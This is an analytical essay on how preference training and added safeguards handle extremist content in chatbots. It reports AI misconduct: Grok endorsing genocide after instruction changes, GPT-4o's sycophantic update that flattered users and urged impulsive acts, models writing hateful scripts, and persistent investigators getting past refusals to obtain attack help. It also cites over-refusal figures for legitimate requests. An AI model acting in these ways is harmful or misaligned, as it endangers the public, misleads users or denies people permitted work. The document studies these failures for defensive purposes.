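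Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to defend a Democratic policy and one to defend its Republican counterpart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models had standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

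GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements when both graded answers for even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar test. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted an answer that sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Later results are similar. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives April 2026 scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7. In its report on the next version, Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the model was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views.

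A high score on the 2025 Anthropic test shows that a developer can deliberately train a model for balance. The test covered only single answers to short requests, so a model that scored well might not stay even-handed through a long argument. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits, including one about not generating propaganda. Anthropic wrote those traits, which supports McIntosh and colleagues' point about predefined values even where the result is politically balanced.

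### Neutrality and a shared minimum

Choosing which subjects a test of neutrality covers is a value choice. OpenAI took its topics mainly from the platforms of the major American parties, and counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for "most viewpoints". Both standards allow a model to treat a call for ethnic cleansing differently from a tax policy, but each developer decides which views its standard excludes. A standard based on party platforms would also change if a major party adopted an extreme position.

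González Barman and colleagues draw on a philosophical argument called inductive risk. When evidence is uncertain, whether to accept a conclusion depends on which mistake would be worse, and that is a question of values. A rater who is unsure whether a post is angry dissent or incitement has to weigh silencing a legitimate complaint against spreading propaganda. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that feedback training may reduce hate speech in Western settings but work less well in places with fewer resources, where raters from elsewhere may miss what a phrase means.

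Some boundaries are still less arbitrary than others. People who disagree about immigration or religion can agree that a chatbot should not help plan attacks on civilians or describe a group as vermin, because they would all want that protection for themselves. A minimum set of shared prohibitions is easier to defend than a claim to complete neutrality, and it suits preference training well if raters do agree on it. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a perfectly representative model would also reproduce racist views, so matching public opinion is not always the right aim.

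People still disagree about borderline cases of the minimum. The African National Congress took up arms against apartheid, and the South African government called it terrorist. A rule against endorsing any ideologically motivated violence would stop a model from defending that decision, even though many people who reject terrorism would defend it. Narrowing the rule to attacks on civilians would help, but someone would still have to judge cases where the target or the facts are in doubt.

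To address such disputes, González Barman and colleagues propose recruiting raters with more varied backgrounds. They argue that individual raters need not be balanced, because feedback from several people who each take a clear stance can produce a balanced model. This would help with coded slurs that only some people recognise, if the developer gives those people's judgements enough weight. But González Barman and colleagues also warn of malicious raters who reward plainly unethical answers. A developer who wants a wide range of views therefore still has to decide whether to accept ratings from people who approve of political violence, and cannot leave that decision to the raters.

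## Incidents and audits of deployed chatbots

The operator of a deployed chatbot gives a tuned model standing instructions, may feed it social media posts or search results, and often filters its inputs and outputs. When the chatbot produces something vile, the cause may be the model or any of these additions. Two products failed publicly in 2025, and each company published an explanation that helps narrow down the cause.

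### Grok in July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI (now SpaceXAI), Elon Musk's AI company. People on X, Musk's social network, can tag it in a thread, and it replies in public with the earlier posts in its context. In early July 2025, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the change to the 4 July weekend, while a co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that it came on Monday 7 July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time that Monday, xAI released a separate code update, which it later said had mistakenly restored old instructions.

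The worst posts came the next day. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that they came after a troll account with a Jewish surname called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok linked such surnames to anti-white activism. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with this supposed problem, Grok named Hitler. Asked why, it described camps and the removal of rights, and called this approach effective because it was total. These replies are extremist content because they endorsed genocide in Grok's own voice.

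xAI said the code update was live for 16 hours before it disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. The company had noticed the posts that morning, so Grok stayed online for at least three hours after that. xAI also removed the published line about political incorrectness the same day. On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and two days later xAI apologised.

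Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's apology at length. xAI said it had run experiments, including removing parts of Grok's instructions, to find which lines were responsible, and it blamed three old lines. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said the instruction to follow tone and context in particular had led Grok to continue in the spirit of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The company removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions.

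### Instructions, threads and training

xAI said that the operator's instructions triggered the failure and that other people's posts supplied much of the content. This is a semantic vulnerability in a product with a very large audience, because ordinary language in the context was enough to change the model's behavior. Musk put more of the blame on users in his remark about compliance. Some users did ask leading questions, but Engadget notes that Grok also produced Nazi references unprompted.

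The published line about political incorrectness may also have contributed. It changed within days of the code update, and xAI gave no experimental figures that would separate their effects. The timing fits the code update better, since the worst posts came within a day of it. xAI also restored the line on 15 July, which suggests the company did not consider it the main cause.

In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and promised to publish them and to stop employees from changing them without review. Two months later, old instructions still returned through another part of the code, and release testing did not catch them.

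Preference training's role is harder to determine. Grok's training did not make it refuse to praise Hitler under these instructions. But xAI's experiments varied the instructions, apparently with the same model throughout, so they cannot show whether different training would have made it refuse. Testing that would require giving the same instructions and threads to models trained in different ways. Training a model to follow instructions also makes it easier for an operator to misdirect, which is the conflict between objectives that Wei and colleagues described in 2023. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by the toxic posts, because such models first learn from unfiltered online text.

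Grok 4, the next version, had a smaller fault that came from web search. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes xAI's explanation of why the model gave its surname as "MechaHitler". The model has no surname, so when users asked for one, without any argument or pressure, it searched the web and found the meme that the earlier posts had created. xAI then changed the instructions again, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on what earlier versions had said.

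### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o bears more directly on human feedback, because the company changed the training itself. It finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the standing instructions that night, which it says reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The instructions partly made up for a fault in the training, rather than overriding what the training taught as they had in Grok's case.

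OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which reflect such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

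A simple formula shows how reweighting could have this effect:

total reward = (1 − w) · r_main + w · r_user

Here r_main is the primary signal, r_user is the signal from users' ratings, and w is the weight given to the ratings. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 3 points higher with users. If w is 0.2, the flattering answer is 1 point worse overall, and ideal tuning with β at 1 would reduce a model's rate of flattering answers from 50% to 27%. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer is half a point better, and the same tuning would raise the rate from 50% to 62%. The flattering answer overtakes the frank one when w passes 0.4, even though both answers' scores on each signal stay the same. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights or said that it combines the signals in this way.

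Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials rely on measures like thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users rate agreeable answers more highly, a trial that relies on their ratings will favour those answers too, so it was unlikely to expose sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related behaviour. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because of the trial results, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests and said that problems with a model's personality or behaviour would count as reasons to block a launch.

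Preference training failed in this case, and release testing did not catch the failure. The incident does not establish that human feedback in general makes models flatter people. Clicks from users who like an answer differ as evidence from the judgements of raters following a guideline, and laboratory studies have also found that the preference for agreement varies greatly between groups of raters. The update also diluted a part of the reward that had been restraining sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and suggested that several changes had combined, possibly including changes to the model's memory of earlier chats. It published no experiment that removed these changes one at a time.

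OpenAI did not report that the update endorsed extremist views. A model that fuels anger could plausibly encourage someone with a violent grievance, but OpenAI reported no such case.

### The Anti-Defamation League's audits

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation founded to fight antisemitism, has run several audits of how chatbots handle hateful material. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) summarises an audit of more than 25,000 chats held between August and October 2025. The chats covered 37 subtopics, so each model had a little over 110 chats per subtopic if the ADL divided them evenly. They included survey questions, open-ended requests, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. The ADL wanted to imitate ordinary users, so it did not try to break the models' safeguards.

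People and AI models both assessed the chatbots' answers in the ADL's tests. Anthropic's Claude came first with 80 points out of 100. ChatGPT came second with 57, and Grok came last with 21 (Jewish Insider, 2026). Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek scored between ChatGPT and Grok. The ADL began testing after xAI had repaired Grok, so the July failure does not account for Grok's low score.

The scores measure how well a model detects and counters hateful ideas, which is a stricter test than whether it promotes them. A model could lose points by accurately summarising a hateful document without adding a warning or a counterargument. Grok's 21 points therefore do not mean that it promoted hatred in four out of five chats. On average, the models did worst on summaries and best on survey questions. According to Tom's Guide, Grok was weak at keeping track of context across several turns and at analysing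 images and documents. Some models did write hateful material on request, such as a video script claiming that Jewish-controlled central banks caused economic collapses.

The ADL sorted the material into anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist categories. Models were best at rebutting old anti-Jewish slanders, such as the claim that Jews control the media, and worst at handling extremist narratives. This may be because raters and training data covered the best-known slanders most thoroughly, but the ADL did not examine how the models were trained.

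The ADL is an advocacy group with a position on what it measures. It counts some hostility to Zionism as antisemitism, and people disagree sharply about when criticism of Israel becomes antisemitic. Someone who disagrees with the ADL's definition might accept the anti-Jewish results but reject part of the overall score. The ADL also rates universities and American states, and it presents the index as a guide for companies and policymakers, so it has an interest in findings that call for action. None of this makes the scores wrong, and a moderate change in the definitions seems unlikely to close the gap between 80 and 21.

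Two other ADL studies suggest that changing the subject or language of a question alters how models respond. *When artificial intelligence learns antisemitism* (Rehov, 2026), an opinion article, describes a March 2025 study that put more than 34,000 queries to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. All four rejected the claim that the American government orchestrated the attacks of 11 September 2001, but three wavered when the question named "the Jews" instead. In July 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported on the other study, in which every chatbot tested was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. This could be because safety training transfers poorly between languages, or because the Persian text in the models' training data contains more antisemitic material or less that rebuts it.

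### Government investigators posing as attackers

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as people planning attacks to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes the results, which the GAO released in November. The investigators tried two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the electricity grid, and used two chatbots for each. All four chatbots declined some requests at first, but within 12 hours of testing, each had supplied information that the GAO thought could assist an attack.

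The GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable", though they contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a date when the targeted event was not taking place. It kept its methods secret and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan. It also warned that the exercise was not statistically representative and could not be used to rank the four products.

The companies disputed what the test had shown. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators anything an ordinary web search would not. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own work. It also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but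 nobody outside the company has verified that result.

Anthropic's objection matters more for judging the danger to the public than for judging whether persistence can overcome a refusal. Persistence did overcome refusals in four leading products, at least for investigators with hours to spend. Because the GAO withheld its techniques, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbots misinterpreted the investigators' intent or answered a series of questions that each looked harmless. They also cannot tell what part preference training played.

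### Extremists who used chatbots

Court cases provide the firmest evidence of real use. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of New South Wales sentenced a teenager who had pleaded guilty to preparing for a terrorist attack in Sydney when he was 14. Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* relays the *Guardian*'s account. The boy said he first saw extremist content on TikTok, then moved on to more violent material and online discussions with people he wanted to impress. He found bomb-making instructions on Telegram and asked ChatGPT about one of the Boston marathon bombers, where New South Wales held terrorists, and security at the Sydney Opera House. The judge found that he had no concrete plan and had obtained no materials.

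The evidence in other cases is weaker. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist content. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), opens with a recent arrest in Montreal. *Southport Inquiry*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, covers testimony to the British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024.

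| Case | Basis for the claim | Reported use of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 2024 | Guilty plea and sentencing remarks | Questions about a convicted bomber, prisons and security |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Allegation reviewed by the inquiry | Part of the planning of a car bombing |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Allegation reviewed by the inquiry | A map of a school, before a stabbing |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Finding by Tech Against Terrorism | Research on explosives, before a deadly blast |
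| Montreal, August 2026 | Police allegation | "Potential planning" of a school attack |

In all five cases the chatbot was reportedly a source of information. None of these accounts describes a model adopting the attacker's ideology or giving it to him. In the Sydney case, the boy said he came to his views through social media and other people.

The Southport inquiry also heard of more than 30 cases, involving 11 AI models and over 70 deaths. These people died in attacks where the attacker reportedly used AI, but the figures don't show that any attack depended on it. The inquiry also covers people fixated on violence, some of whom have no ideology, so not every case is extremist in the sense used here.

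At least one court case involved a chatbot that encouraged an attacker. In 2023 an English judge sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for going to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail, who wanted revenge for a 1919 massacre by British troops in India, had told a companion chatbot on the app Replika about his plan, and it had replied approvingly. He was psychotic at the time, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. The case is evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a violent intention, but it is weak evidence of how current assistants behave.

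Some extremists use models whose safeguards have been removed instead of trying to persuade a model with words. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-identified Nazi took one such model, gave it a persona and sold access to it. The model answered questions about explosives and praised a named terrorist. Tech Against Terrorism found it while testing 162 models, three in five of which would answer questions about planning a mass-casualty attack. Removing safeguards alters the model itself, so it is not semantic manipulation, and better training against persuasive wording would not prevent it.

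The product and its sale are documented. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, says he fears that such a chatbot will coach a vulnerable teenager. Jonathan Greenblatt, the ADL's chief executive, says that models may help to accelerate the spread of hateful narratives. Both warnings may turn out to be right, but neither man points to a person whom a chatbot has radicalised in this way.

### What the number of cases leaves out

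The known cases came to light mostly because someone carried out an attack or the police searched a phone. Court records would seldom include a would-be attacker who gave up after a refusal, or someone whose views a chatbot softened. Chatbot use among attackers also needs to be compared with use among similar people who did not attack anyone. Rehov cites a report that 54% of American teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork. If that figure held for teenage attackers, about half of them would have used a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect on violence.

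The companies know more, but their figures are hard to interpret. Brian Fishman of OpenAI told the Southport inquiry that the company had made more than 200 referrals to the police in one quarter over credible and imminent attack planning. That number depends on how many people use ChatGPT, how well OpenAI detects such conversations and where it sets its threshold for referral, so a rise would not necessarily mean more danger. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over repeated questions about gun violence, but did not tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The account's user later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

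Researchers would need a random sample of conversations, including ones in which nothing went wrong, to measure how often chatbots reinforce extreme views. To find out why, they would also need to see the chatbot's standing instructions and any retrieved text, and to rerun the conversation with one element changed. xAI ran a similar test on Grok's instructions, but no outsider has been able to repeat it.

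## Methods added to human ratings

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer rely on human ratings alone to keep their chatbots from producing extremist content. Between them, they also use written rules, training against automated attackers, and filters. McIntosh and colleagues have a stronger case that RLHF is inadequate if these methods fix problems that ratings cannot, rather than ones that better ratings might also have fixed.

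In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) drew an early distinction between tractable and fundamental problems. They called a problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that was no longer RLHF. They described the boundary as soft and thought better RLHF could still ease the fundamental problems.

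Some weaknesses that let wording or context change a model's values are tractable, and others are fundamental. Casper and colleagues list biased raters and exposure to deliberate attacks as tractable. The fundamental problems they list include that a reward model can learn the wrong feature from correctly labelled examples, and that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Coded neo-Nazi requests are partly tractable, because a developer can add the codes it knows about to the training data, and partly fundamental, because people can always invent others.

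Long conversations are expensive to rate, a problem Casper and colleagues also call fundamental. A rater who can read 20,000 words a day could judge 100 exchanges of 200 words each or two conversations of 10,000 words each. With a fixed budget, rating more long conversations means rating fewer examples of everything else.

Casper and colleagues recommended combining safety measures that fail in different circumstances. They warned that such measures may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems affect machine learning in general.

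### Written principles and reasoning

Before the AI feedback stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model uses a written principle to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then learns from the rewritten versions.

Using a model as the judge makes comparisons much cheaper, including those of long conversations. It could also help with coded language, since developers can instruct the judge to look for dehumanising meaning whatever the wording. But a judge built on a similar model may miss the same things as the model it is training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a judge's instructions can encourage sycophancy.

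Another approach trains the model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. The training examples show how to identify the purpose of a request, the rule that applies and the answer that follows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reasoning helps the company's models follow its policies and resist attempts to bypass them.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of safety reasoning on four open models in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They suspected that ordinary safety training teaches a model to spot signs of harm without working out why a request is harmful. To test this, they switched off the early attention heads that carried the most information about reasoning problems. Probes could then no longer distinguish true answers from false ones, but they could still distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly. This is weak evidence for their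 suspicion, because the safety information was present at every layer and would probably have survived the loss of any small set of heads.

The training results are more informative. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over direct requests and 20 ways of disguising them. The requests cover 44 categories of harm.

| Model | Base | Safe sample answers | Safe answers with reasoning | DPO | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
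|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3% | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 9.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.4% | 30.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

If the two sets of sample answers were otherwise comparable, adding reasoning helped every model, with the largest gains for Mistral and Llama 2. But the reasoning had to be about safety. General reasoning examples left the rate between 16% and 28%. Two Microsoft models built for reasoning, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, also did much worse on safety than the models Hu and colleagues had trained.

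### Alignment-Weighted DPO

In about 15% of the failures Hu and colleagues examined, a model reasoned correctly but gave an unsafe answer, or reasoned badly but gave a safe one. Ordinary DPO compares whole outputs, so it cannot separate errors in the reasoning from errors in the answer.

Alignment-Weighted DPO splits each output into its reasoning and its final answer. The model writes several outputs for each prompt, and another model scores the harm in the reasoning, in the answer and in the whole. The researchers keep pairs of outputs whose overall scores differ by more than a set threshold. For each pair, the loss is

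w_r · L_r + w_a · L_a, where w_r = d_r / (d_r + d_a) and w_a = d_a / (d_r + d_a)

L_r and L_a are the ordinary DPO losses for the reasoning and the answer, and d_r and d_a are the corresponding differences in harm between the chosen and rejected outputs. If the rejected output's reasoning is 1 point more harmful than the chosen output's and its answer is 4 points more harmful, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8, so training concentrates on the answer.

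Most of the improvement in the table does not depend on this weighting. On Llama 3.1 8B, training on safe sample answers followed by ordinary DPO had already cut the success rate to 1.0%. The reported percentages fit a test of 440 requests in 21 forms, or 9,240 prompts. Ordinary DPO would then have failed on about 92 prompts and the weighted version on about 75, a difference that could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues report that the weighted version did better on safety and general knowledge in a separate comparison that used the same model and preference data for both methods.

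The weighted method helped most with requests in other languages, cutting the success rate from 26.4% to 4.1% on Llama 2 and from 13.4% to 1.7% on Mistral. On requests that used persuasion techniques, it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on three of the four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the success rate was 0.55% with the weighted method and 0.14% with ordinary DPO. Persuasive wording is closer to the manipulation that McIntosh and colleagues describe, so the weighting adds little in the cases most relevant to their claim.

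A rival method, STAIR, also did better than Alignment-Weighted DPO when both started from Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. After three rounds of STAIR training, 1.3% of attacks succeeded and the model scored 71.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With Alignment-Weighted DPO, 2.9% of attacks succeeded and the model scored 65.3%, but training took only one round.

MMLU measures a model's general knowledge, so a model could score well on it while refusing most questions about terrorism. The low success rates in the table may therefore have come with a loss of usefulness that the main results do not measure. Hu and colleagues say ordinary DPO can reduce general knowledge, and cite a fall from 48.3% to 41.5% for Mistral. But the same score, with the same spread, appears for Llama 2, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

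### Latent Personality Alignment

A model that has learned to refuse known harms may still fail to refuse new ones. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, tried training character traits without mentioning any harm, using 66 statements like those in personality questionnaires. The model learned to agree with 45 that expressed conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability, and to disagree with 21 that expressed malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. They hoped to strengthen one good character among the many that a model can play.

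Learning the right replies to 66 statements is easy, so Le and colleagues made it harder with latent adversarial training. For each statement x with correct reply y, an algorithm looks for a change δ to the model's activations h(x) that pushes it towards the wrong reply. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right reply anyway:

minimise over the weights: max over δ of loss(h(x) + δ, y)

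The loss is high when the model gives the wrong reply. Training took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 minutes for an earlier form of latent adversarial training, which used about 150,000 ordinary examples and up to 4,500 harmful ones.

Trait training reduced the average failure rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 6.9% to 2.6% across six collections of harmful requests. Le and colleagues conclude that trait training generalises better than training on specific harms, but here they compared the trained model only with the untreated one. Although the trait training did not cover these harms, Meta had already trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so the traits may have strengthened refusals it had already learned.

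The training protected an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, less than it protected Llama 3. Two automated attacks that reword requests in ordinary language succeeded against Llama 3 in 25% and 26% of cases before the training and in 3% and 6% after it. Against Llama 2, their success rates fell from 15% to 11% and from 21% to 20%. The choice of traits matters, because reversing them to reward malice and penalise conscientiousness raised one attack's success rate against Llama 3 from 26% to 38%. Yet the reversed model resisted some other attacks better than the untreated one did, which suggests that part of the protection comes from the training procedure itself.

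The treated model lost little general ability. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.4%, and its score for conversation quality fell from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 10. It still answered 99% of ordinary harmless requests, but it refused 97.3% of requests in a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. Le and colleagues count this as an improvement on the earlier method's 99.6%. They give no rate for the untreated model, so it is unclear how much of the excessive refusal their training caused.

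### Later words and longer conversations

Developers can also change which parts of an answer and which turns of a conversation the training covers. Young's remedy for shallow refusals is to train the model on answers that have already gone wrong. Developers could extend this to whole conversations by training on long exchanges in which the model has drifted, each followed by a reply that returns to its normal position.

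Long example conversations take people a lot of work to write, so a model can play the user instead. OpenAI uses automated attackers, including a model called GPT-Red, to find prompts that get past its models' safeguards, and trains the models to resist them. It then tested GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, against attackers that were not used in training and that adapted over several turns. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted them better than earlier models did, which is some evidence that the training also helps against unfamiliar attacks.

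Astra passed a test only if it resisted every attempt the attacker made. This is a demanding standard, since a model that gives in to 1% of independent attempts has a 37% chance of resisting all of 100 attempts.

OpenAI scored the replies by whether they could help someone do harm. A model that came to agree with a user's dehumanising argument might therefore pass if it gave no practical help. Conversations in which the user argues sincerely would need their own test and training data.

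### Classifiers as a separate layer

A classifier is a separate model that reads the user's message, the chatbot's answer or both, and estimates whether the text breaks a rule. The product can then withhold the answer. Some classifiers read the chatbot's activations, much as Tam's probe did. OpenAI has added classifiers of this kind to detect cyber abuse. It combines classifiers with trained refusals and with checks on conversations after they end.

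The benefit of adding a classifier depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the model. If a model answers 10% of extremist requests and the classifier misses 10% of those answers at random, 1% of the requests get an answer through. If the classifier misses the same coded wordings that got past the model, up to 10% do. Classifiers that check the output have an advantage because an answer can be plainly extremist even when the request was not. Layers still do not guarantee safety, since the GAO's investigators obtained help from four complete products with whatever filters the companies had in place.

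Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag legitimate messages if extremist ones are rare. Suppose 100 messages in a million are extremist, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 95 extremist messages and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the flags would be mistakes.

The developers' published accounts of this trade-off mostly concern cybersecurity. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models, but can inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company's classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests while it works on their accuracy.

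### What the developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models and publish the results in system cards, documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of answers that did not break the company's rules on extremism and hate:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, text | 94.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
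| Hate, text | 96.5% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Extremism, text and images | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Hate, text and images | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.4% |

OpenAI built the text tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and ran them without the product's filters and at the lowest reasoning setting, so these scores are not failure rates in ordinary use. It found no statistically significant change in extremism or hate between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the text tests may be too small to show one. All the extremism scores are consistent with a set of just 53 conversations, of which GPT-5.5 Instant would have failed three and Sol five. With so few conversations, Sol's true failure rate on similar cases could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%.

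OpenAI also ran tests with simulated users over long conversations, but these covered mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, not extremism. For Astra, it added conversations in which violent intent is clear only when several messages are read together, and it reports significant gains over GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to Anthropic's summary, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as its predecessor over several turns. Safety instructions in the consumer product improved both results, and Anthropic reports the same benefit for Claude Opus 5. Part of the protection therefore comes from these instructions, and a company that builds on the model without them would not get that part.

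In an earlier test closer to the question of semantic manipulation, a tester presented a conversation about violent extremism as creative writing. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out that the requests were escalating but kept writing scenes about the emotional mechanics of recruitment, adding critical framing and disclaimers. Anthropic attributes this to the weight the model gives to the framing of the current message, which made it better at resisting open escalation but easier to sway with a plausible new frame. The training therefore had a mixed effect on the model's resistance to semantic pressure.

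All these figures and descriptions are self-reported. None measures whether a model's stated views become more extreme under sustained argument, the effect McIntosh and colleagues say they observed.

### Refusing legitimate requests

A historian may need a summary of a Nazi pamphlet, and a moderator may need to know what a coded slur means. Confusing words with meaning lets coded hatred through, and it can also block these requests. The earlier example model took off 3 points each for alarming words and dehumanising meaning, so a text that quotes slurs for a historian would lose 3 points although it deserved no penalty. If the untuned model would have written that text 80% of the time, ideal tuning with β at 1 would cut that to about 17%.

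Training examples that separate words from meaning would reduce both kinds of error, whereas making a model more cautious overall reduces one and increases the other. In Anthropic's cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Developers must still choose training data carefully, since XGUARD's fine-tuning made Llama 2 less safe.

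Recent models may handle harmful requests more safely and refuse fewer harmless ones. OpenAI says Astra improves on its predecessors in both ways, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Nguyen and colleagues found that preference training with ORPO led open models to refuse about a third of harmless requests that sounded alarming.

None of these results gives a separate rate for history, journalism, counter-extremism work or political dissent. The overall rate could be low even if the rate for a small group, such as researchers who study terrorist propaganda every day, is high. Dissent is the hardest to measure, because graders would first have to agree on which defences of an uprising are legitimate.

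Testers also disagree about what makes a good answer. OpenAI treats excessive or judgmental caveats as a fault, while a model can lose points in the ADL's audit for omitting a warning from an accurate summary of a hateful document. A historian would probably prefer the plain summary, but a teenager who came across the same document might be better served by one with context.

### What people still decide

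All of these methods still involve human judgement. Anthropic still employs crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. People also write the principles that AI judges apply and the policies that models reason about, and most of the judges have learned from human feedback.

Trait training also involves value choices. Le and colleagues rewarded rule-following, but a loyal member of a violent movement follows rules too. Their training seems to rely on what the model had already learned about which rules are good, much of which probably came from Meta's earlier safety training.

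Someone has to set the classifier score at which the product withholds an answer. In the example above, a stricter threshold might catch three or four of the five extremist messages that got through, but also block thousands more legitimate ones. Raters can help estimate those numbers, but the company has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.
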